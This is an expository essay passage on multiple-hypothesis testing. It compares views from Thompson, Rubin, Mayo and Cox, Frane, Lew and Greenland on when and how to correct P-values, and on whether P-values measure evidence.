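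An incomplete record could be worse than useless for alpha-investing. If groups published only their significant results, each paper would add 0.05 to the pool and no failed test would reduce it. After ten such papers the pool would be 0.55, and the eleventh group could claim a finding with a P-value of 0.27.

Journals and data owners could make it easier to find other groups' work on the same data. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires authors who use open datasets to list all publications on similar questions in the same data, and to explain how their significance threshold allows for multiple testing. Suchak and colleagues propose that data owners issue application numbers, which every resulting paper would have to quote. Neither measure would reveal all the tests that a group ran but did not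 report, and the journal's rules do not specify which of the listed studies an author should count.

### Paying for other people's tests

A test with a stricter threshold misses more real effects. Suppose a test has a normally distributed statistic and would detect an effect 80 per cent of the time at a threshold of 0.05. Alpha-debt reduces this to 71 per cent if the test comes second, 50 per cent if it comes tenth and 25 per cent if it comes hundredth. Under alpha-spending, the tenth group would have a 10 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Neyman warned that lowering alpha can leave an experiment with so little chance of detecting even a large effect that it is not worth performing.

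A reviewer thought it wrong that good researchers should suffer because worse ones had tested the data first. The dataset might be perfect for an idea that nobody had thought of when it came out. The reviewer wondered whether some of the alpha could be saved for later or awarded on merit. The idea that a dataset decays at all was questioned in another comment. If a theory makes a precise prediction and other data support it, why should any number of earlier tests reduce the dataset's ability to confirm it?

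Thompson and colleagues conceded part of this. They changed their abstract to say that a dataset becomes less useful for finding new effects if researchers correct for the growing number of tests. The quality of the data does not change. They also said that latecomers can use the standard threshold if they show that their hypothesis is distinct from those already tested. This protects a latecomer's good idea, but it also gives every latecomer a reason to call their hypothesis distinct, so researchers can again dispute how many tests belong in the family.

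Aharoni and Rosset describe a scheme in which the manager of a database sets the threshold for every test and charges each user for new data, which go into the database for everyone to use. Later thresholds are lower, but the sample is larger, so later users need not miss more effects. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) points out that the scheme is seriously limited because the new samples must be as good as the old ones and come from the same population. For example, researchers can no longer recruit more people for a survey of Americans in 2003.

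Correcting for everyone's tests can also discourage researchers from sharing data. Under alpha-spending, a team that plans to release its dataset has to test its first hypothesis at 0.025, while a team that keeps its data private can use 0.05. After the release, each careless test uses up part of the pool, so the owner has a reason to restrict access. Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of the procedures can reward sharing, keep data open and hold the false positive rate steady at the same time. Alpha-debt rewards sharing and keeps data open but does not hold the false positive rate steady. They say alpha-investing rewards sharing and holds the rate steady, although in their own version the first team must also test at 0.025.

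### Using less of the data

Dale and colleagues think the familywise error rate is the wrong thing to control across many groups, because it is lowest when all the groups make their false positives together. Another drawback of alpha-spending and alpha-investing is that they need central coordination, which groups that don't know of each other lack.

They propose instead that each group draw its own random sample from the dataset and test only that. Suppose a dataset covers a million people and each group needs 10,000. A central office that handed out samples with no overlap could serve 100 groups. If groups draw at random without coordinating, two samples will have about 100 people in common, or 1 per cent of each, and the correlation between the groups' test statistics will be at most about 0.01. By the paper's formulas, around 1,000 groups could then work on the dataset before the variance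 in the number of false positives rose 10 per cent above its value for independent tests.

Each group would still use 0.05, so if no effect were real, 1,000 groups would produce about 50 false positives. Together, their tests would form the long run that Neyman described, in which the actual share of errors is close to 5 per cent. This would not satisfy someone who wants readers to be able to trust every finding about a dataset.

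A reviewer had suggested a similar idea to Thompson and colleagues, in which each researcher could use only a random tenth of the data. They rejected it because earlier results would still influence what later researchers chose to test. This is a small problem after one earlier paper, since about nine tenths of the second group's sample would be people who were not in the first group's sample. But after 50 such papers, nearly everyone in the dataset would have been in at least one sample, so a group that took its hypothesis from those papers would be testing it largely on the people whose data had suggested it.

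## The view that the correction must match the claim being made

Alpha-debt, alpha-spending and alpha-investing all make B's threshold depend on A's test. Mark Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University, thinks B can ignore A's test because B has claimed nothing about v2. On this view, researchers should base their threshold on what they claim. If a result is significant for one group and not for another, either the groups are making different claims or one of them has used the wrong threshold.

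### Three kinds of claim

Rubin and others distinguish three kinds of claim that a researcher with several tests can make. The table applies them to v2 and v3, first with the original P-values and then with 0.03 in place of 0.001.

| Claim | What the researcher needs | Threshold per test | P = 0.001 and 0.04 | P = 0.03 and 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 is related to v2 or v3, or both | At least one significant result | 0.025 | Supported | Not supported |
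| v1 is related to both v2 and v3 | Two significant results | 0.05 | Supported | Supported |
| Two separate claims, one about v2 and one about v3 | One significant result for each claim | 0.05 | Both supported | Both supported |

Only the "or" claim needs a correction. If v1 is related to neither variable, a false positive in either test is enough to produce the claim, so the researcher needs to control the familywise error rate. If the "both" claim is false, at least one of the two null hypotheses is true, and the researcher goes wrong only if the test of that hypothesis gives a false positive, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. A separate claim about v3 depends on one test, so there is only one opportunity for a false positive.

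The lone researcher tested both variables at 0.025 and reported v2 but not v3. That threshold is for an "or" claim, but the researcher used it to make two separate claims. Rubin would have the researcher report both findings, as A and B do. Thompson and colleagues also want the verdict not to depend on who ran the tests, but unlike Rubin, they would correct the threshold whether one researcher or two ran them.

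Researchers can always construct an "or" claim, but they may have no use for it. Rubin's *multiple testing*, a summary of this work, uses the example of a study of how alcohol use varies with gender, age and nationality. Nobody has a theory that either men drink more than women, or the young more than the old, or the English more than Italians. Rubin writes that researchers need not worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking".

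The psychologist Daniel Lakens reaches similar thresholds by correcting separately for each theory being tested. Suppose one theory predicts an interaction between two factors, and a rival predicts that at least one of the factors has an effect of its own. The experiment needs three tests. Lakens uses a threshold of 0.05 for the interaction and 0.025 for each of the other two tests, rather than dividing alpha by three.

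Lakens also points out that a researcher who requires two significant results can sometimes loosen the threshold for each. If an experiment and its close replication must both give significant results, a threshold of 0.2236 for each gives a false positive rate of 0.2236², or 0.05. This works because both experiments test the same null hypothesis. It would not work for v2 and v3, because if v1 were strongly related to v2 but not to v3, the first test would almost always be significant and the researcher would wrongly claim both relationships about 22 per cent of the time.

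According to the last column of the table, a researcher with P-values of 0.03 and 0.04 may say that v1 is related to v2 and that it is related to v3, but not that it is related to at least one of them. In a review of Rubin's argument, the statistician Jelle Goeman objects that a precise claim should not need weaker evidence than a vague claim that follows from it. A better test removes the difficulty for these two P-values. It rejects the joint null hypothesis if either P-value is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05, and its false positive rate is exactly 0.05 if the two individual tests are independent.

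But with P-values of 0.60 for v2 and 0.04 for v3, the researcher could still claim a relationship with v3 rather than with "v2 or v3". This makes sense if the researcher named v3 in advance, because they then had only one chance of a false positive instead of the two they would have had if they had been willing to accept either variable. But Rubin does not require researchers to name v3 in advance.

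### Corrections that do not fit the claim

Rubin calls a correction inconsistent if researchers lower the threshold as if to make an "or" claim but then make only separate claims. This inconsistency seems common. In a review that Rubin cites, García-Pérez examined 109 papers, from two psychology journals, that had corrected for multiple tests. Every paper interpreted its tests one by one, and none drew a conclusion about a joint null hypothesis.

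In one of Rubin's examples, researchers asked people to imagine that the police were interviewing them about a theft in a bookshop. Some also had to imagine that they had done something else unlawful there, and the researchers expected this group to be more evasive. The P-value was below 0.001 for deception and 0.042 for reluctance to share information. Because there were two tests, the researchers used a threshold of 0.025 and described the results as only partly in line with their hypothesis. Rubin thinks the results fully supported it either way. If the hypothesis was that the group would be more evasive in at least one respect, one result below 0.025 was enough. If there were two separate hypotheses, each could be tested at 0.05, and both P-values were below that.

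Rubin blames habit as well as confusion. In another example, one of the researchers told Rubin that they made the correction because a peer reviewer asked for it.

An inconsistent correction reduces power, but Rubin's examples do not show that controlling the familywise error rate has to reduce it this much. In each of the three studies Rubin chose, one P-value was below 0.025 and the other was between 0.025 and 0.05. Holm's stepwise method would have made both results significant in all three studies while keeping the familywise error rate at 0.05.

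### A run of decisions or one inference

Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, also match the correction to the purpose of the test, but they consider how the researcher arrived at the claim as well as its content. They first ask whether the aim is to keep errors rare over a series of decisions or to judge one particular piece of evidence. A researcher who screens thousands of genes to decide which to follow up is making a series of decisions, and mainly needs to keep the proportion of false leads low. For this, Mayo and Cox suggest controlling the false discovery rate.

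To judge particular evidence, they look for the repetitions that show how well the procedure could have exposed a mistake in this case. Their principle is that data are strong evidence against a null hypothesis only if the procedure would very probably have produced a less extreme result if that hypothesis were true.

Suppose an investigator tests 20 independent sets of data on different but related effects and reports only the smallest P-value, which is about 0.05. Each relevant repetition includes the whole search through 20 results. If none of the effects is real, the smallest P-value will be 0.05 or less about 64 per cent of the time, so Mayo and Cox would report roughly 0.64 instead of 0.05. Their reason is that a search which so often finds something by chance is a poor guide to whether this effect is real, rather than how often the investigator will be wrong over a career.

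They contrast this with an experiment that studies several factors at once and reports a P-value for each. Each P-value is then used to answer a separate question, and it is "in a sense a technical accident" that the answers come from the same data. By this reasoning, B's 0.04 needs no correction if B set out to test v3. If B ran ten independent tests and kept v3 because it had the smallest P-value, the corrected P-value is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 0.34.

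Whether a correction is needed also depends on why the researcher chose the analysis. A researcher who tries an analysis with and without logarithms and keeps the more significant result needs a correction. According to Mayo and Cox, no correction is needed when the researcher switches to logarithms because the relationship is plainly curved, and the switch may make the P-value more trustworthy.

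Mayo and Cox then ask whether searching a database for a match to a criminal's DNA requires the same adjustment as hunting through 20 effects. The investigator compares the sample with one person after another and stops at the first match. This search also involves many tests and a conclusion based on the one that succeeded, but Mayo and Cox think the adjustment would be wrong here. Somebody certainly left the DNA, and Mayo and Cox assume that the test rarely misses a true match or reports a false one. Each non-match therefore practically rules out one person and slightly strengthens the case against whoever eventually matches.

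Suppose the criminal is one of 1,001 people in a database, all equally likely at the start. The test always matches the criminal, and it wrongly matches 1 innocent person in 10,000. If the first person tested matches, the probability that this is the criminal is about 0.91. If the match comes after 900 non-matches, the probability is 0.99, because only 100 other candidates remain. The search through 20 effects differs because none of them has to be real, so 19 failures make the one success look more like luck.

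The DNA argument depends on the criminal being in the database. If all 1,001 people are innocent, the chance of at least one false match is about 9.5 per cent, and it grows with the size of the database. Similarly, when researchers search for a variable related to v1, there may be none.

### Four tests of one hypothesis

Several tests can also bear on one claim when none is enough to establish it alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Two Unexpected Multiple Hypothesis Testing Problems*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes using survey data to check a reported link between ambidexterity and authoritarianism. He chose four political questions that seemed related to authoritarianism and tested whether ambidextrous people answered each one differently. The P-values were 0.049, 0.008, 0.48 and 0.052. Alexander took them as support for the link, since two were below 0.05 and a third was very close. Readers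 replied that four tests required a threshold of 0.05/4, or 0.0125, which only the 0.008 result meets.

Alexander doubted this, and imagined testing a hypothesis in a hundred different ways and getting a P-value of 0.04 every time. A hundred such results should be more convincing than one, but the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0005, so all of them fail. Holm's method does not help, because its first step uses the same threshold. If the null hypothesis were true and the tests were independent, the chance of all hundred P-values being 0.04 or less would be below 1 in 10^139.

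The Bonferroni correction gives this strange result because it is based only on the smallest P-value in the set. It was designed to test whether the best result is better than chance would produce, so the other 99 count only as extra chances of a lucky result. Testing whether the results as a whole fit the null hypothesis requires combining them. Fisher's method multiplies the P-values together and calculates how often chance would give a product at least as small. For Alexander's four, the product is about 0.00001, and the combined P-value is 0.0033 if the tests are independent.

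| Claim about the four questions | Comparison | Verdict at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is linked to ambidexterity, judging by the best result | 0.008 with 0.0125 | Supported |
| At least one is linked, judging by all the results together | 0.0033 with 0.05 | Supported |
| All four are linked | 0.48 with 0.05 | Not supported |
| Each is linked, as four separate claims | Each P-value with 0.05 | Supported for the first two questions only |

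The tests in the first two rows both reject the same joint null hypothesis. The smallest P-value is better at detecting one strong link, while the combination is better at detecting several weak ones. The P-value of 0.0033 is probably too small, because the same people answered all four questions and one chance pattern could have affected several answers. Shuffling the data, as in Mandl and colleagues' adjustment, would account for this.

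A small combined P-value would still not show that authoritarianism is what the four questions have in common. Alexander noticed that opposition to immigration was strongly linked to ambidexterity but libertarianism was not, and concluded that the two could not be equally good measures of the same thing.

A and B face a similar choice. If their P-values were 0.03 and 0.04 and the tests were independent, neither would pass a threshold of 0.025, but the combined P-value would be about 0.009. If v2 and v3 measure the same thing, that is fairly strong evidence that v1 is related to it. If v2 and v3 are unrelated, the combined P-value doesn't test the claim that either group is making.

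### Reporting only the test that succeeded

Suppose B tests 20 variables, finds that only v3 is significant, and publishes a paper that mentions no others. The paper makes one claim based on one test. Does that claim need a correction for multiple testing?

Mayo and Cox would say that the 0.64 error rate applies to B's claim about v3, because B searched. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, disagrees. On Rubin's account, an error rate belongs to the test as the researcher reports it, and the imagined repetitions include only that test. The 0.64 is the chance of wrongly rejecting the joint null hypothesis for all 20 variables, which B has not claimed to reject. Using it to judge the claim about v3 would be a fallacy of division, which treats a property of a group as a property of each member. Rubin compares B to someone who tests 20 athletes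 for drugs and announces only the positive result, where the other 19 tests do not make the test any less accurate for the athlete who failed it.

Rubin is right that the test of v3 has the same false positive rate whether or not B ran 19 others. But selective reporting has a large effect on what readers see. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses at 0.05. The null hypothesis is true in 900 cases, and in the other 100 there is a real effect that the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting. They get 45 false positives and 80 true ones. If they publish only significant results, every published test of a true null hypothesis is a false positive, compared with 5 per cent if they publish everything.

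The share of false positives among the significant results is 45 out of 125, or 36 per cent, with or without selective publication. But selective publication hides the other 875 results, which readers would need to estimate that share. In *The preregistration revolution* (2018), Nosek and colleagues argued that if researchers admit that only 1 of 20 analyses was positive, readers can recognise it as a likely false positive. Rubin replies in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) that the familywise error rate gives no information about any one of the 20. Rubin is right, but readers can still reason as Effingham and Price do and take the 19 failures as a sign that real effects are rare among hypotheses of this kind.

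The share itself changes if the tests are different routes to the same claim. If each of the 1,000 claims had 20 independent chances to succeed, about 577 of the 900 false claims would get through, along with nearly all of the 100 true ones, and 85 per cent of the published claims would be false. Rubin's reply is that the tests still concern different statistical hypotheses. In one of Rubin's examples, a researcher compares two groups and gets a P-value of 0.061, removes an outlier, gets 0.032 and reports only the second result. Rubin counts "no difference with the outlier removed" as a new null hypothesis with its own error rate of 0.05. (Mayo's approach would give at most 0.098. The true figure would be much nearer 0.05, because the two tests share almost all their data.)

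This argument keeps the 0.05 correct, but only for a narrower claim than the one most readers care about. They want to know whether the groups differ, and the researcher had two chances to find that they do. Rubin extends the argument to researchers who test repeatedly as data come in and report only the final test. On this account, the researcher who tested halfway through a study, and had a false positive rate of 8.3 per cent, could report 5 per cent by not mentioning the first test.

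Rubin adds that nobody can calculate the error rate of an open-ended search, because a researcher who keeps testing until a result is significant would run a different number of tests on another sample. Gelman and Loken's forking paths raise the same difficulty. But this difficulty does not justify reporting the rate as 0.05, since it is almost certainly higher.

Rubin accepts that hidden results can mislead. In a cartoon Rubin uses as an example, scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean and find a link with acne only for green. If they report that "jelly beans cause acne", they conceal 19 results that may count against that claim. Rubin regards this as a bias in the scientific conclusion, not a higher false positive rate. Rubin relies on critical discussion to expose it, since readers will ask why anyone would test only green jelly beans, and points out that preregistration cannot reveal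 hidden results in unplanned analyses. But Rubin also notes that researchers could avoid questions about other colours by leaving the colour out of their report.

### Whether a corrected test supports individual claims

Rubin argues that separate claims need no correction and that a corrected test cannot support them. If a researcher tests v2 and v3 at 0.025 and only v2 is significant, Rubin would let the researcher conclude only that v1 is related to at least one of v2 and v3. The medical researcher Thomas Perneger made a similar point in 1998. He compared using the Bonferroni correction to a doctor ordering 20 laboratory tests and learning only that some are abnormal.

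Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, answers that this describes a single overall test and not 20 tests that each have a corrected threshold. The Bonferroni correction limits the familywise error rate whichever of the null hypotheses are true, a property that statisticians call strong control. For v2 and v3, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever the truth about v2, the chance of at least one false positive in the two tests is no more than 0.05.
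2. A false positive for v3 is one way for that to happen.
3. The chance of a false positive for v3 therefore cannot be more than 0.05 either. (It is in fact 0.025.)

A researcher who controls the familywise error rate can name the specific variable that appears to have an effect. Goeman thinks that textbooks cause confusion by explaining this error rate only for the case in which every null hypothesis is true. If 20 colours of jelly bean are tested without correction, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent if no colour causes acne, and still 60 per cent if two do.

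In a 2026 paper, Rubin replies to Goeman, whose argument is much the same as Frane's. Rubin says that a joint test treats its hypotheses as interchangeable parts of a whole, so inferring something about one part from the whole is again a fallacy of division. This does not answer the three steps above, which do not require the hypotheses to be interchangeable. It would be a fallacy of division to conclude that the chance of an error about green jelly beans is 0.64 because the chance of at least one error is 0.64. But an upper limit on the chance of at least one error is also an upper limit on the chance of each particular error.

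Rubin's stronger reply is that researchers who make only separate claims have no reason to correct for the sake of a guarantee about the whole set. Frane's argument shows that researchers can make separate claims after a correction, but it doesn't show that they need a correction to make them. Whether to correct then depends on whether anyone needs the guarantee. Goeman thinks readers often do, because it means that at least 95 per cent of studies contain no false positive. But Goeman would accept uncorrected tests if the researchers presented all the results side by side with equal emphasis, which is close to what Mayo and Cox say about experiments with several factors.

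Frane and Rubin agree about many cases. If a drug could win approval by beating a placebo on any one of five outcomes, the chance of wrongly approving it would be about 23 per cent without a correction, so both would correct. Neither would correct if the drug had to beat the placebo on all five.

They disagree about separate claims, where Frane has to say which tests belong together. Frane admits that this choice is partly subjective, but compares it to choosing a sample size or alpha, which researchers can also do well or badly. Counting every test in a career would usually be extreme, and so would treating each test in isolation. He suggests that readers are typically interested in one investigation. By that standard, the lone researcher has a family of two tests, while A and B have one test each if they work independently. Their verdicts can therefore differ again, which is what troubled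 Thompson and colleagues.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2022), in another review of Rubin's work, agrees with Rubin and says that many specialists in epidemiological methods have long held the same position. But he objects that Rubin considers only full correction or no correction. A multilevel model is a middle option. It estimates all the effects together and pulls each estimate towards their average, moving the least certain estimates furthest. How far it pulls them depends on how much the effects seem to vary, so the other results can weaken a finding or support it. v2 and v3 alone would provide little information about that variation, but the 28 predictors of depression in NHANES could provide much more.

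## The view that a P-value measures the evidence in one dataset

The P-value for v3 is 0.04 whether one researcher tests both variables or A and B test one each. Only the threshold changes, and thresholds exist to limit error rates. Someone who just wants to know how strongly the data count against the null hypothesis can leave the 0.04 uncorrected and use no threshold. A, B and the lone researcher would then all report 0.04 for v3.

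Lew, a pharmacologist, defends using P-values to measure the evidence in one dataset by distinguishing local evidence from global error rates. Local evidence is what one set of data shows about a specific null hypothesis, and the P-value is an index of it. A global error rate is how often a procedure goes wrong over many uses, which depends on alpha and not on the observed data.

Lew thinks fixed thresholds suit large clinical trials, which usually end in a single decision that, if wrong, can bring an ineffective treatment into use. Laboratory experiments are cheaper and quicker, and each one influences the design of the next, so a false positive may do little harm before someone checks it.

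### Twenty colours of jelly bean

Local evidence and global error rates can support opposite conclusions. In the jelly bean cartoon, green was the only one of 20 colours with a P-value below 0.05, and Lew supposes that it was 0.003. This would be an encouraging result on its own, but it is slightly above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. If no colour causes acne and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 P-values will be 0.003 or less is about 0.058.

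Lew argues that the correction leaves the evidence about green unchanged:

1. The scientists collected separate data for each colour.
2. Testing mauve and beige later could not alter the data they already had for green, and testing purple first could not alter them either unless something was badly wrong with the experiment.
3. The evidence about green is in the green data, so the other tests did not alter the evidence.

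He adds that one significant colour out of 20 is what we would expect if the green colouring caused acne. The scientists had first tested mixed jelly beans and found no link with acne, but a mixture contains less of the green colouring, so that test could have missed the effect.

The argument is convincing if "evidence" means only what the green data show. Lew borrows three questions from the statistician Richard Royall: what do the data show, what should I believe, and what should I do? A P-value helps mainly with the first. The 19 other results could affect what the scientists believe about green, as Effingham and Price's argument implies.

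Lew also says the contradiction is only apparent, because the Bonferroni correction tests the joint null hypothesis for all 20 colours and not the null hypothesis for green. This is less convincing because, as Frane argued against Rubin, the corrected threshold also limits the chance of a false positive for green.

Lew's practical advice does not depend on that point. The scientists should report the exact P-value for green, say that they tested 20 colours, and treat the conclusion as provisional. He quotes the statistician John Tukey, who pointed out that people would react differently to a very unusual hand of cards if they knew it came from a million deals instead of one. The scientists should then test green again on new data. They would have chosen the colour in advance, so they would not need to correct for the other 19. This is easy to do in a laboratory, but A and B can do it only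 if somebody can collect more data on v1 and v3.

### P-values and error rates

Describing a P-value of 0.003 as a 0.3 per cent risk of error confuses a measure of evidence with an error rate. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*, argue that most researchers confuse the two, and give examples of statisticians doing so as well. One textbook, quoted in a reply to their paper, gives "p-value" as another name for the significance level.

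A researcher who tests many true null hypotheses at an alpha of 0.05 will reject 5 per cent of them. When a null hypothesis is true, all P-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely (at least if the data are continuous), so the significant ones are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with an average of 0.025. If the researcher reports the P-value of each significant result as its risk of error, the reported risk will therefore be, on average, half the real error rate.

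Hubbard and Bayarri recommend either reporting the P-value as evidence, without alpha, or reporting alpha and only whether the P-value was below it. Ting compares the P-value in Neyman and Pearson's approach to a coin flip used to make a decision, because neither can show whether the decision is correct.

Two statisticians who replied to the paper thought that P-values and thresholds could be used together. Kenneth Berk pointed out that a published P-value lets each reader apply their own threshold. Matthew Carlton thought that the P-value gives a sense of how far the data depart from the null hypothesis, but that people who have to act on the results, such as drug regulators, also need alpha. Using both is reasonable if readers choose their thresholds before they see the P-value. Otherwise, someone who gets a P-value of 0.036 can choose 0.05 if they want to reject the null hypothesis and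 0.01 if they do not, as one of the textbooks Berk quotes warns.

Hubbard and Bayarri also doubt that P-values are good measures of evidence. They accept that a smaller P-value means more evidence than a larger one, but think it is unclear how much evidence a value such as 0.05 represents. They recommend a formula that gives a rough minimum for the share of true null hypotheses among results with a P-value near p, if half of all the null hypotheses tested are true:

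minimum share = 1 / (1 + 1/(−e × p × ln p))

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The minimum is 29 per cent for a P-value of 0.05, 26 per cent for 0.04 and 4.5 per cent for 0.003. Carlton objected to a similar comparison, arguing that the two percentages measure different things. Alpha limits the share of true null hypotheses that researchers reject, whereas the formula concerns the share of null hypotheses that are true among those with a given P-value. Someone who distinguishes between the two percentages can still use the P-value as a measure of evidence, but should not treat 0.04 as strong evidence.

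### Distance from a model

In *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023), Greenland argues that much of the criticism of P-values as evidence applies to only one of two quantities called P-values.

A divergence P-value is based on how far the data are from what a model predicts, measured for example by the squared difference between two group averages divided by the variance of that difference. The P-value shows where that distance falls in the distribution of distances expected under the model. Greenland compares it to a percentile on a college admissions exam, which describes how a candidate did but does not determine whether the college should admit them. Karl Pearson used P-values this way in 1900, long before his son Egon and Neyman developed their theory of tests.

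A decision P-value is defined by a rule for rejecting a hypothesis. Statisticians design the rule to keep the false positive rate at or below alpha and, within that limit, to detect as many real effects as possible. The P-value is the smallest alpha at which the rule would reject the hypothesis given the observed data.

The two P-values are usually equal for a hypothesis that specifies a single value, such as a 50% probability that a coin lands heads. They can differ when the hypothesis covers a range of values, and Greenland thinks that in those cases only the divergence P-value makes sense as a measure of evidence. His criterion is coherence, which requires that if one hypothesis implies another, the more specific one must not have the larger P-value. For example, data must fit the claim that an average is between 0 and 10 at least as well as they fit the claim that it is exactly 5.

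A decision P-value can violate this. Suppose a researcher takes one measurement with an instrument whose errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The hypothesis is that the true value lies between −σ and σ, and the reading is exactly σ.

1. The claim that the true value is exactly σ fits the reading perfectly, so its P-value is 1.
2. The divergence P-value for the whole range is the largest P-value of any point in it, which is also 1.
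3. The decision rule rejects the range if the reading is too far from zero in either direction. False positives are most likely when the true value is at one end of the range, so statisticians set the error rate there. If the true value is σ, the chance of a reading of σ or more is 0.5, and the chance of a reading of −σ or less is 0.023. The decision P-value is the sum, 0.523.

The decision P-value is therefore 1 for the single point σ but only 0.523 for a range that contains σ. This is absurd for a measure of fit, because the true value cannot be σ without being in the range. It does not make the rule a bad one, however, because using the divergence P-value instead might reduce a test's chance of detecting an effect from 80 per cent to 71 per cent.

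The choice of P-value can also change whether a result is significant. If the reading is 2.8σ, the decision P-value is 0.036 and the divergence P-value is 0.072. At an alpha of 0.05, two groups could disagree about the same measurement and the same hypothesis, even with no other tests to adjust for.

Greenland suggests converting P-values to bits by taking −log₂ P, so that each bit adds as much surprise as one more head in a row from a fair coin. B's P-value of 0.04 is 4.6 bits, between four and five heads in a row. The green jelly bean result is 8.4 bits and the corrected threshold is 8.6 bits, so they differ by much less than one coin toss.

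Greenland insists that a P-value can count against a model but not for it. For example, one toss that lands heads is entirely compatible with a fair coin but is little evidence that the coin is fair. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, notes that recent guidance likewise describes the P-value as a measure of compatibility between data and model.

The model includes the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation. Naimi (2026), in *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context*, illustrates this with a trial in which patients with ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that affects the spine, took either tofacitinib or a placebo for 16 weeks. The main outcome depended on the patients' own reports of improvement. Tofacitinib has distinctive side effects and changes blood test results, so some patients may have guessed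 that they were taking it and felt better because they expected to. This could produce a small P-value even if the drug did nothing for their arthritis. Neither a lower threshold nor a correction for other tests would solve this problem. Naimi suggests comparing tofacitinib with another active drug instead of a placebo.

### How local is the evidence?

Even an uncorrected P-value depends on results that did not occur. Fisher argued that a small P-value means either that the null hypothesis is false or that something rare has happened. Hubbard and Bayarri object that this rare event is the whole set of results at least as extreme as the observed one. Many of those results would have been much stronger evidence against the null hypothesis, so Hubbard and Bayarri think that including them makes the actual result seem like stronger evidence than it is.

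Greenland can reply that the other results only provide a scale. Anyone who counts the observed data as evidence against the null hypothesis must count more extreme data as stronger evidence, and the P-value gives the observed data's rank on that scale. This explains why the calculation should include more extreme results, but it does not settle which results could have occurred. The P-value still depends on that set of possible results, as an exam percentile depends on who else took the exam.

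The 12 coin tosses with 9 heads and 3 tails had different P-values under two stopping rules. Lew's reasoning about green jelly beans implies that the choice of stopping rule did not change the evidence in the tosses, because it did not change the tosses. But it did change the P-value, so the P-value cannot measure only the evidence in the tosses.

Lew gives his own example of this difficulty, in which a researcher compares two groups of five, gets a P-value of 0.07, adds five observations to each group and gets 0.002. In simulations where researchers extended the experiment only if the first P-value was below 0.1, the false positive rate was about 0.06 with a threshold of 0.05. Lew accepts that the error rate has risen, but he considers 0.002 to be the same evidence as if the researcher had planned ten observations per group from the start. He wants the researcher to report how the sample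 grew and, if possible, repeat the experiment.

This amounts to a convention of calculating P-values as if the final sample size had been fixed in advance. It makes results easier to compare, but the data do not require it. Someone who accepts Lew's reasoning could also ignore unobserved results altogether and compare likelihoods instead. Lew has a better case for ignoring the other jelly bean tests than for ignoring a stopping rule, because testing other colours does not change which results were possible in the test of green.

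### The same P-value from different samples

If P-values measure evidence, one might expect equal P-values to represent equal evidence. Suppose one coin lands heads 15 times in 20 flips and another lands heads 5,103 times in 10,000. In a test of whether the coin is fair, both results have a P-value of about 0.04. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is five times as likely as a fair coin to give the first result, but a fair coin is more than 10^70 times as likely as the biased coin to give the second.

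Lakens (2021), in *Why p-values should be interpreted as p-values*, makes the same objection in terms of power. If a test has 50 per cent power to detect an effect, a P-value of 0.04 is more likely when the effect exists than when it does not, but with 99 per cent power it is less likely. For a test statistic that follows a bell curve, 0.04 is about four times as likely with the effect at 50 per cent power, and about three times as likely without it at 99 per cent. Raising the power from 50 to 99 per cent takes a sample almost five times as large.

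Lakens was responding to a proposal by Stefanie Muff and colleagues that researchers describe P-values in words, with those above 0.1 labelled as little or no evidence. He points out that three studies with a P-value of 0.168 each give a significant P-value of about 0.017 when combined by a standard method, which would be strange if each contained no evidence. He would rather have researchers say that they will act as if there is an effect until new data prove them wrong, and state the maximum error rate of their procedure. *The evidence contained in the P-value is context dependent* (Hartig, 2022) also responds to Muff and colleagues' proposal.

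Greenland replied in the comments on Lakens's post that this criticism assumes Neyman and Pearson's kind of P-value. He says a divergence P-value describes only how much the data conflict with a fair coin, and both coin results conflict with it to about the same degree. Judging whether they support a particular biased coin requires a comparison with that coin. In his 2023 paper, Greenland adds that no single number captures everything people mean by evidence, just as trousers need both a waist size and a leg length.

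Under this reply, the P-value remains a measure of misfit, but its use is more limited. Someone who calls 0.04 "moderate evidence" usually means evidence for an effect large enough to matter, and to judge that, they also need the estimated effect and the sample size. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) list dependence on sample size among the reasons many statisticians reject P-values as measures of evidence. They also cite the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement that a P-value "by itself" is not a good measure of evidence. Lew uses P-values as indices of evidence, but he calls this principle sound because he never intends them to be used by themselves.

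### Results that stand out

People pay most attention to small P-values, which tend to come with exaggerated effects. Lew simulated 100 experiments with five observations each, drawn from a population with an average and standard deviation of 1. Across all experiments, the median estimate of the average was 0.97. Among those with a P-value below 0.05, it was 1.2, and the median standard deviation was 0.78. Researchers often report an effect as the average divided by the standard deviation, and the median of this ratio was 50 per cent too large in the significant experiments.

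The problem is worse when a test has little power. Suppose the true effect is as large as the standard error, the typical size of the error in its estimate. The estimate then has to be almost twice the true effect to be significant at 0.05 in a two-sided test, so every significant estimate in the right direction is much too large. A researcher could keep the false positive rate at exactly 0.05 and still publish exaggerated effects, because an exaggerated estimate of a real effect is not a false positive.

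Lew replies that the exaggeration comes from focusing on selected results, not from P-values themselves. This is true, but selection also affects how impressive the P-values look. If none of the 20 colours causes acne and the tests are independent, the smallest P-value will be below 0.034 half the time. Greenland would say that each P-value still correctly describes how far its own data are from the model. But a reader who sees only the smallest one needs to know about the other 19 tests to judge how unusual such a small P-value is.

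If the scientists retest green jelly beans with a sample size based on the effect they first saw, the new experiment will probably be too small, because that effect was exaggerated. If the true effect is half as large, they will need about four times as many people for the same chance of detecting it.

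## The view that only the probability of the observed data counts

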